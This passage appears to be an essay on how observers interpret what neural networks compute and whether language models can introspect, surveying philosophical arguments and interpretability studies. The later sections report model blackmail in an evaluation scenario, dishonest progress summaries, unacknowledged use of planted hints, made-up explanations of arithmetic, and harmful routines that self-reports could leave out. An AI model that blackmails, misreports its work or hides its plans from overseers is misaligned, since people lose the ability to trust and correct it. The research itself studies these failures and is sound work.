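Shagrir's full device has a second gate that receives the same inputs. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. With the first grouping, the device adds. The first gate gives the left digit of the sum and the second gives the right digit, so 1 and 1 produce 10, which is two in binary. With the other grouping, both gates compute OR, so the device doesn't add.

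One could object that the device really computes a function with three levels, and that both readings simplify it. Shagrir replies that we classify a device by the function that matters for its task. If two people each use such a device for adding, the devices do the same computation for them, even if only one has a distinct medium level. He also suggests a version in which the gates' voltages carry the first function and their temperatures carry the second, so there may be no deeper function.

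What a system's states are about can therefore help determine what it computes. In an example Shagrir borrows from the philosopher Martin Davies, part of our visual system works out depth from the differences between the two eyes' images, while a physically identical part of a distant creature's auditory system works out a property of sounds. Shagrir supposes that the visual task depends on one grouping of the signals and the auditory task on another. Scientists would then describe the two parts as doing different computations, although no measurement inside them could tell them apart. Frances Egan regards content as a gloss on a computation. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she sums up the challenge to her view, which is that if content sometimes settles which computation a system performs, the description of the computation is partly a gloss too.

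### Does a rock run every program?

Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain kind. John Searle similarly held that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it matched the program's structure. If they are right, we learn nothing about an object from the fact that it carries out a computation.

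*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's proof. A finite-state automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. Suppose the rule is that A and B alternate. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Call its states during the first minute s₁, during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. If "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" counts as A and "s₂, s₄ or s₆" counts as B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the rule requires. Other groupings would produce any other sequence.

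Chalmers objects that Putnam's construction only matches a record of one run. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to a state that counted as B whenever it was in one that counted as A. But if someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that isn't on the list. The automaton may also have states C and D that didn't come up during those seven minutes. An implementation needs physical states that would take the rock from C to D, and the construction doesn't provide any.

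Chalmers then shows that an object can meet these demands with just a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, we can count the successive clock states as A, B, A, B and so on, and when it is at 2, we can count them as C, D, C, D. If the object were in any state that counted as C, it would then reliably move to one that counted as D. The same construction works for every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers eventually responds by defining computation through a class of automata that constrains a physical system far more tightly.

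The triviality claim is already much less of a threat for a language model, because the model's computation takes inputs. Searle's wall has no way to take a typed letter and add it to a document, but researchers can give a model any prompt, intervene on its states and see what follows. This lets them test the "would" statements that Chalmers requires.

His reply still leaves two things open. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. Bishop finds it odd that removing parts a machine never uses during a run should change what it experiences during that run. His worry is mainly about consciousness, and matters less to someone who only wants to predict what the machine will do next time.

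Shagrir's gate shows the other gap. It behaves as its table specifies no matter how its inputs were produced, so both groupings pass Chalmers's test. Shagrir claims only that some systems implement more than one computation, and he notes that Chalmers's argument doesn't count against that.

### Rabbits, dots and rewards

W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about language in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist learning an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the question, because the linguist must first translate "the same as", and if she takes it to mean "part of the same animal as", the answers fit rabbit parts too. Quine concluded that two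 complete translation manuals could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other, with no fact about which is right.

A pellet is small and dark but isn't food, so showing one to the frog at least separates the readings "food" and "small dark thing". No experiment can separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit parts" for the linguist, because no one can show a rabbit without its parts. The same problem would arise for a probe trained to detect rabbits.

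Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, discuss a state that seems to have two meanings at once. Suppose that X is the motion of some dots and Y is their colour, and that two neurons fire at the rates

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

If X is 3 and Y is 1, the rates are 2 and 1. An observer can't work out X or Y from either rate alone, but the sum of the rates is X and their difference is Y.

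Hacohen and Vishne's main case is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Two macaques watched moving red and green dots and reported either the main direction or the main colour, depending on a cue. Most of the recorded prefrontal neurons responded to a mixture of features. But across all the neurons, activity varied with motion along one direction and with colour along another roughly perpendicular to it.

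According to Hacohen and Vishne, a state that represents one thing cannot also represent another. For example, a state that means "red" is wrong if it occurs for a green dot moving left, but a state that means "red or moving left" would be correct for the same dot. One state can therefore have two contents only relative to two different things, such as two tasks or two readers. They argue that both tasks occur together in nature and only a researcher's interest singles one out, so the content depends partly on the researcher.

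They compare this to a person whose legal spouse in one country is not her legal spouse in another. But both marriages are facts about those countries' laws, regardless of which country a visitor is interested in. Likewise, what a state means for a given reader could be a fact about that reader. In the macaque experiment, an observer could also treat the two directions as separate vehicles with one content each. The example shows that a list of numbers can hold two facts, but it doesn't show that observers help to create its meaning.

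Brian Tomasik accepts that what a physical system computes depends on how it is interpreted. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering about which physical systems have feelings, he proposes considering all interpretations at once and giving the better ones more weight. He suggests, for example, measuring an interpretation's complexity by the length in bits, K, of the shortest program that translates the physical states into states of the computation, and making the weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. An interpretation that needs ten more bits then gets about a thousandth of the weight. Putnam's reading of the rock gets very little weight for a long computation because it needs an enormous list. Tomasik would also give more weight to interpretations that hold reliably and would still have held if the inputs had been different.

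In his example, an agent receives rewards as binary numbers. It repeats an action after rewards of 0011, 0110 and 0111, then stops after 1111, 1011 and 1000. In ordinary binary these are 3, 6 and 7, followed by 15, 11 and 8, so the agent stops just when the rewards get larger. In a common code for signed numbers, the last three are −1, −5 and −8, and the agent's behaviour makes sense without further assumptions.

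Tomasik admits that judging interpretations by simplicity alone would favour trivial ones. For example, any process implements a two-state machine if everything before noon counts as the first state and everything after noon as the second. He considers also scoring interpretations on how well they predict physical details, but then the laws of physics might score highest.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

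Interpretability researchers use a more demanding test than Putnam's. They propose an algorithm with explicit intermediate steps, then check whether an intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding change to the algorithm. For example, a language model should complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". If A is the first name to appear and B is the second, the algorithm records whether the four names in the completed text would follow the pattern ABBA, as here, or ABAB. It then outputs A for ABBA and B for ABAB.

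To test this, an experimenter takes the pattern from another sentence, which has the order ABAB, and patches it into the model's run on this one. A map φ rewrites each state as a new list of the same length, part of which should hold the pattern. The experimenter replaces that part of φ(h₁), from this sentence, with the same part of φ(h₂), from the ABAB sentence, then uses φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into an ordinary state. If the model uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer. The experimenter trains φ to make this accuracy high.

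Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in practice means rotating or reflecting the space of states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed that restriction and proved that some map would then fit any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
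- Every layer has some possible state that would lead to each output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for networks in use, although the second and third can fail. The second matters a great deal because, if a state identifies the input exactly, a flexible enough map can in effect carry out the algorithm's steps itself, then convert the result into whichever state makes the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

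The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. Their small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, received four items and judged whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. For algorithms that work out one or both of these equalities first, linear maps fitted much worse at the third layer, so an observer might infer that the equalities are represented mainly in earlier layers. With flexible maps, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer. Even on an untrained network, the most flexible map reached over 80%. Another algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their map was too small for it.

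They then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task about names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though these models couldn't do the task and so didn't meet the fifth assumption. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model got better at the task.

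### Counting the explanations

Ambiguity can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted. For each circuit, they listed the ways of labelling every neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under every swap of activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

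Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

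Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For one XOR network, four of 56 formulas fit, and Méloux and colleagues write out all four. One amounts to "at least one, and not both" and another to "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons but swap the names of 0 and 1, so a neuron labelled "not both" in one is labelled "both" in the other. The remaining two formulas add a redundant step.

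Other differences are more substantial. In the same network, training produced a neuron very like Shagrir's gate, with three levels of activation. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when neither is, and highest when exactly one is. An observer who puts the boundary between 0 and 1 at an activation of 0.777 will label the neuron "not both", while one who puts it at 0.987 will label the neuron "exactly one".

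### Which readings can an observer rule out?

Requiring a simple map excludes maps that do the computation themselves, including those that fitted the algorithm to untrained Pythia models. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps for this reason but can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned some of the task. Allowing only linear maps would rule out a correct reading if the network stored the information nonlinearly. Requiring a simple map doesn't settle whether Shagrir's gate computes AND or OR, because each reading needs only one threshold. Méloux and colleagues doubt that an observer should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

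Testing on new inputs excludes maps that have memorised their training examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested flexible maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low, although the same kind of map did well on new examples with familiar names. How much a test excludes therefore depends on how different the new inputs are. Testing can't distinguish two readings that agree on every possible input, as they do for Shagrir's gate.

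It is more useful there to look at which parts of the system respond to the output. Suppose the gate's output powers a lamp that lights above 5 volts. The boundary between medium and high then affects the rest of the system, and AND describes when the lamp lights. For a lamp that lights above 2.5 volts, OR is the right description. This test excludes groupings that nothing responds to, such as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" in Putnam's rock. But if both lamps are connected, both readings still fit, each for its own lamp. Many neurons also feed into later ones that just add up weighted numbers, with no boundary that an observer could use to separate 0 from 1.

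A similar check applies to circuits, because a circuit that works when the rest of the network is removed may be a backup that the intact network hardly relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which would rule out a circuit if those parts turn out to matter.

Training history helps to exclude readings of networks that have never learned anything. On the accounts that derive content from past success, an untrained network's states have no content yet, so a perfect fit to one shows only what the map can do. Researchers can use an untrained copy as a control, as they do with probes. History can also help us decide which task a system performs. If a factory had adjusted Shagrir's device until it added correctly, we would have good reason to read its first gate as AND. But training usually rewards only a network's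 outputs, so it can't distinguish two internal algorithms that give the same answers. Méloux and colleagues found that training their networks to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly.

### When the surviving readings agree

Even together, these tests don't guarantee a single reading. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which they don't have to, because an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a system. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

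This view is convincing for Shagrir's gate. Someone who calls it an AND gate and someone who calls it an OR gate expect the same voltage in every case, and each can translate the other's description once they compare thresholds. The same is true of formulas that differ only in which value is labeled 1.

However, the readings have to agree on all the cases that matter, not just the tested ones. An observer who tested Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps only on familiar names would have had no warning that the maps fail on unfamiliar ones. The rival labels for the chatbot's falsehood signal lead to different predictions about new cases, so an observer still has to choose between them.

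Suppose that two readings of an agent predict exactly the same behaviour, but one describes a signal as reward and the other as punishment. An engineer who only wants to predict what the agent will do could use either, but someone who cares about the agent's welfare would need to know which is correct, unless they agree with Tomasik that feelings are something we attribute to a physical system and that there is no further fact about which reading is correct.

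## Can a network report what its own states mean?

We would normally find out whether a signal means reward or punishment to a person by asking them. Language models can also answer questions about themselves, and their answers are worth studying because a network's later layers already use its internal states to produce behaviour, whereas an observer who trains a probe has to guess how the network uses them. If the parts that produce words can also use a given state, the model might be able to describe it in English.

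The part of a network that produces reports is one more reader of its internal signals, and it may use a signal differently from the parts that drive the rest of the model's behaviour. Suppose an inspector phones a college to ask what the nine o'clock bell means. The porter who answers takes his tea break when it rings, so he says it means "tea break". This is true for him, but it doesn't help the inspector predict what will happen in the examination hall. If the porter has read the exam timetable, he may give the right answer for the hall, but that answer would come from the timetable and would be the same if the bell were broken.

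### When a report counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, defines introspection by conditions that researchers can test. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it may just be repeating what it learned in training. Experimenters can test for dependence by changing the model's internal states without changing the visible text, as in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026).

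The state's influence on the report must also stay inside the network. A model that has mentioned bread in five sentences may conclude from them that it is preoccupied with bread, but any other reader could conclude the same. That inference doesn't involve what philosophers call privileged access. You have such access to your own hunger, which other people have to infer from your face or your words.

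*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example that fails this condition. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that the model was relying on cues in the sentence that any reader could have used.

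Lindsey adds the more demanding condition that a model must register a thought as a thought before putting it into words. Otherwise, if experimenters stimulate neurons that push a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become likely. Lindsey acknowledges that the study has only indirect evidence that the model meets this condition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar demand in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, pointing out that everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as judging the mood of a film review. A report can therefore depend on a state without being about it.

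Causal dependence can also be hard to establish. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes Morris and Plunkett's worry that a report may match a state without depending on it. For example, a hard question could put a model into a state of uncertainty and, by a separate route, make the words "I'm not sure" more likely. The report would be accurate, but the model would have given the same report without the state.

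### Explanations made up afterwards

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the model's training data presumably included many descriptions of the method. Lindsey describes such misreported calculations as failures of accuracy.

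People do this as well. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. None gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using the same common-sense theories an onlooker would use.

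Answer position also affects language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which every multiple-choice example in a prompt listed the correct answer first, and the models followed the pattern. In other experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

Mistakes like these show that a fluent and plausible explanation is weak evidence that the speaker has access to the process it describes. They do not rule out introspection in general, since a shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings can still be right that she has a headache.

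### Predicting oneself

If a model has privileged access to its own states, it should be able to report something about itself that an outsider can't work out from records of its behaviour. Binder and colleagues (2024) tested this by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and training a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it had information that wasn't in the records.

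The model may not have needed to inspect its states, though. It could have simulated itself by running the same computation it would run in the real situation, as Singh and colleagues note and Binder and colleagues acknowledged. Similarly, a woman can predict which of two jokes will make her laugh by imagining each one, without knowing why she finds it funny.

Song and colleagues (2025) asked models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities that models assign to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. This negative result doesn't necessarily contradict Binder and colleagues, who asked about different things and had trained their models for the task. Lindsey concludes that models do predict themselves better than they predict other models, because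 the predictor and its target have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show that models are aware of their own processing.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made guessing harder by training GPT-4o to make choices according to random weights, which determined how much each attribute of an option counted. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have worked them out from what people usually prefer. It could still report them fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, it may have stored a fact about itself during training and not observed anything while it was choosing.

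Other studies have asked models to report a measurement of their states directly. Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's states along one of the directions in which they varied most, and sorted sentences into two groups by the result. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences better than chance. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the lists of numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them, and it did as well as the model or better. In a related test, they used a direction that had no obvious connection with the sentences' meaning, taken from a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

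They found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs, where a model had learned that the capital of France is Paris but the prompt contained evidence for Rome. The model had to report the internal strength of one of the beliefs on a three-level scale. For the learned belief, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier that received only the starting lists for "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. The correct labels came from the model's internal states, but the text was enough to predict them.

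### Adding a thought and asking about it

Lindsey avoided this problem with a method called concept injection, in which he created the state that the model had to report. For each of 50 random words, he recorded a Claude model's state after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state after the same request about other words. The difference gave him a direction for the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the direction to its residual stream while it answered.

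A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the concept first, it might have inferred the thought from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the thought was injected at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

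To test whether the injection just made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey repeated the injections with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not say yes more often. Another control tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought just to talk about bread. The new prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections. These controls make it likely that some part of the network registers the disturbance. However, the model also described some injected thoughts as "overly intense" or standing out unnaturally, and there is no evidence that those details came from its states.

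In another experiment, Lindsey had the model read a sentence and say which word came to mind, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had also injected the direction for "bread" before the replaced answer, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, and gave a reason why it had come to mind. Injecting the direction after the answer did not have this effect. So the model's claim about its intention depended on an earlier internal state, but the reason it gave was made up.

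In these experiments, the model may be detecting something quite unspecific. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injections in large open models. The models could often detect that something was wrong without being able to identify the concept, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues added a condition that used only the prompt, with no injection, to push the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported these prompts as injections, even when their instructions explained the difference. What they detect is therefore better described as an unusual current state than as someone's alteration of their activations.

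### The circuit behind the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of an open model, Gemma 3 27B, that produce these reports. They injected 500 concepts and traced the effects in the model's MLP layers. Certain features, which they call gates, push the model to answer "No" by default. An injection activates many other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. Each carrier responds to some kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

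To check this, the researchers reset the most important gates to their activity without an injection. The share of injections the model detected fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates respond to disturbances in opposite directions, so the model isn't simply measuring how far its state lies along one "yes" direction.

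Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Returning the gates to their usual activity reduced this only to 46.2%. This suggests that at least two mechanisms produce a report, one that affects whether the model reports a thought at all and another that helps it identify the thought. A model can therefore report no thought even when it could name the concept if its answer were made to begin with "yes".

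The circuit is stronger evidence of causal dependence than a correlation would be, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents its states as its own. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state gets too large. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without being any more introspective than a smoke alarm. The gates and evidence carriers are more complicated than this rule, but they too might only detect unusual states.

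### Training a model to report accurately

In a 2023 paper on AI systems and moral status, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to give better self-reports. Researchers would train a model on many questions about itself whose answers they already know, without rewarding particular answers to the questions they care about, such as whether it is in pain. Perez and Long hoped that the model would learn something like introspection and that the skill would carry over to those questions. They suggested checking whether the model's reports were consistent across contexts and between similar models, and comparing the reports with evidence from its internal states.

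The main objection is that training shapes a model's reports about itself, whether or not it changes what the model can detect. Macar and colleagues found that before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported detecting an injected thought about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one. They also found that in OLMo, another open model, the false reports almost disappeared after training on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

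But training a model as an assistant can also suppress correct reports. Macar and colleagues removed a direction from Gemma's states that is associated with refusing requests. At the injection strength used in this test, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims of an injection rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. They also cite Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that a Qwen model's middle layers registered injections that the model denied in its answers. Giving that model accurate information about introspection raised its detection rate from 0.3% to nearly 40%.

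Training a model for the task can produce much higher scores. Macar and colleagues trained a fixed list of numbers and added it to one MLP's output on every prompt. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts left out of the training, with no false claims. A fixed list can't hold separate instructions for every concept, so the model probably had much of the ability already. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with only 7 billion weights learned to detect and name concepts absent from its training.

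Like a probe, a model trained to report in this way learns from labels that an observer supplied, and it may learn a new way of reading the state that the rest of its behaviour doesn't depend on. It may also learn to guess the answer from the prompt. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) therefore uses interventions during training. If a researcher changes the state and keeps the text the same, guessing from the text no longer gives the right answer. The paper also reports that the parts of the network that detect anomalies help to report the model's ordinary signals as well as injected ones.

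*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether the decision and the report share computations inside the network. This check is relevant to the porter's mistake because a report that shares the decision's computations is less likely to describe some other use of the signal. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that training a model to explain itself takes much less data than training it to explain another model. This would make sense if the training gives the model a way to express information it already has.

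### States that can be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model can report. They draw on global workspace theory, which holds that most processing in the human brain happens in specialised systems that work separately, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many systems can read. We can then talk about it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether some of a model's states play a similar role, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

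They find these states with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which builds on the local effect of a direction. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the state h changes the final state, both at the same token and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers J. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

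Here norm is the usual rescaling step, and W is the matrix used in the model's final multiplication. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be built by adding together a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

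They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" scored highly in the lens. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered that it had been thinking of rugby. In a larger version of the test, they used Lindsey's method to find directions for concepts, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the part outside, though both changes were scaled to the same size.

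Some of this is expected, because they chose the lens's directions for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the same directions also carry reasoning that the model does not write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 similar problems.

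Many parts of the network can use the same direction. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. MLP layers also amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A few attention heads specialise in carrying these directions from one token to another, and switching off 1% of the heads reduced the rate at which the model reported injected concepts from 54% to 9%.

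The J-space doesn't hold much at once. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's states and is mostly empty in the first third of the layers. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at a time. But when the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared after the model had read the first few.

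### Reporting one thing and doing another

Some behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
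| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every kind of task, so an observer who only read the lens would have no reason to distinguish between the tasks. The parts of the model that name the language use this signal, but the parts that continue the passage don't seem to. After the swap, the model reports that the language is French and keeps writing in Spanish. The report satisfies causal dependence because it follows the state in the J-space, but it is false and misleading about what the model will write.

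In another test, the model had to continue a passage whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46", or "65" after the swap. The question had brought the length into the J-space. So even a correct answer about an internal state may come from a copy that the question created, while the original guides the behaviour.

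In the heaviest version of an ablation that removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on problems with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell nearly to zero. The ablation hurt its mathematics much less when it could write out its working, perhaps because it then had less to hold in the J-space.

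A milder ablation also changed how models describe experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally describes thoughts and feelings, but with part of the J-space removed it described itself in a detached, mechanical way. It described a person waiting for bad news the same way. The J-space is therefore needed for rich descriptions of anyone's experience. This experiment doesn't show that the model's descriptions of itself are accurate.

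A model also doesn't always put into words what is in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases. In a test where an assistant could blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" before the model had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, but in 13 when the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake". So the model's recognition that the scenario was artificial had helped prevent blackmail, although it wasn't the only reason for its restraint.

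One result complicates the objection that training changes only what a model says. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions in cases where an agent had faked a software bug and the model had to summarise its progress. Its dishonesty score, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing directions for words related to ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22. Training the model's answers had altered the internal states that guided its other behaviour. Training on self-reports could likewise change more than what the model says, but it might also change the states that the observer wanted to learn about.

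### What a model cannot tell us

If Gurnee and colleagues are right, asking a model about its states works best for the small part of its processing that enters the J-space. For the rest, its answers may leave this out or give a plausible guess, as they did about addition. The model might still report some of these states if a question brings their content into the J-space. In related work by Bogdan and Lindsey, models stored facts about a person in one form while the text was discussing that person, and stored the same facts in another form if the text had mentioned the person earlier. The models could use only the first form to answer explicit questions.

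The boundary of the set is uncertain because the J-lens is approximate. It has directions only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It can show that "spider" and "legs" are present, but not how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some of its results, and they don't know whether the early layers lack reportable states or the lens fails to read them. The averaging could also hide a signal like s in the small network, whose opposite effects on reader B cancel out.

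The greatest safety concern is harmful behaviour that has become automatic. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful routine without using the J-space, just as it breaks lines without any number appearing there. The model could then answer "What are you planning?" honestly and still leave the routine out.

The same limit matters for welfare. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested a model with an injected state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and an observer could still decode it where the model formed its answer. Yet with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions. After training, it could name the state without error, so the information was available to a reader that had learned to use it. Before training, the model may have been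 unable to put the state into words, or it may have learned to deny such states, and it would answer "no" in either case.

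## Can an observer read another system by comparing it with themselves?

Someone who sees a child fall off a bicycle and cry knows what such a fall feels like and assumes, without being told, that it feels the same to the child. People reason about chatbots this way too, often without noticing. This reasoning is hard to check when the observer is a person, but easier when the observer and the system it observes are both neural networks whose internal states an experimenter can inspect.

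### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill set out the reasoning for this comparison in 1865, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*. He found that in his own case, something happens to his body, then he has a feeling, and then he behaves in a certain way. In other people, he could observe only what happened to their bodies and how they behaved. Because their bodies were like his, he concluded that a feeling connected the two in them as well.

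Bertrand Russell gave a more general version of this argument in *Human Knowledge* (1948). Let A be a mental state such as thirst, and B a piece of behaviour such as saying "I'm thirsty". If I find A before B whenever I can check for both, then A probably comes before most other cases of B, including those where I can't check. The conclusion is only probable, since a recording can also produce the words "I'm thirsty".

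The standard objection is that observers can check the comparison only in their own case. Someone who finds a coin in one box out of a billion has little reason to expect coins in the others, even if they open that same box a thousand times.

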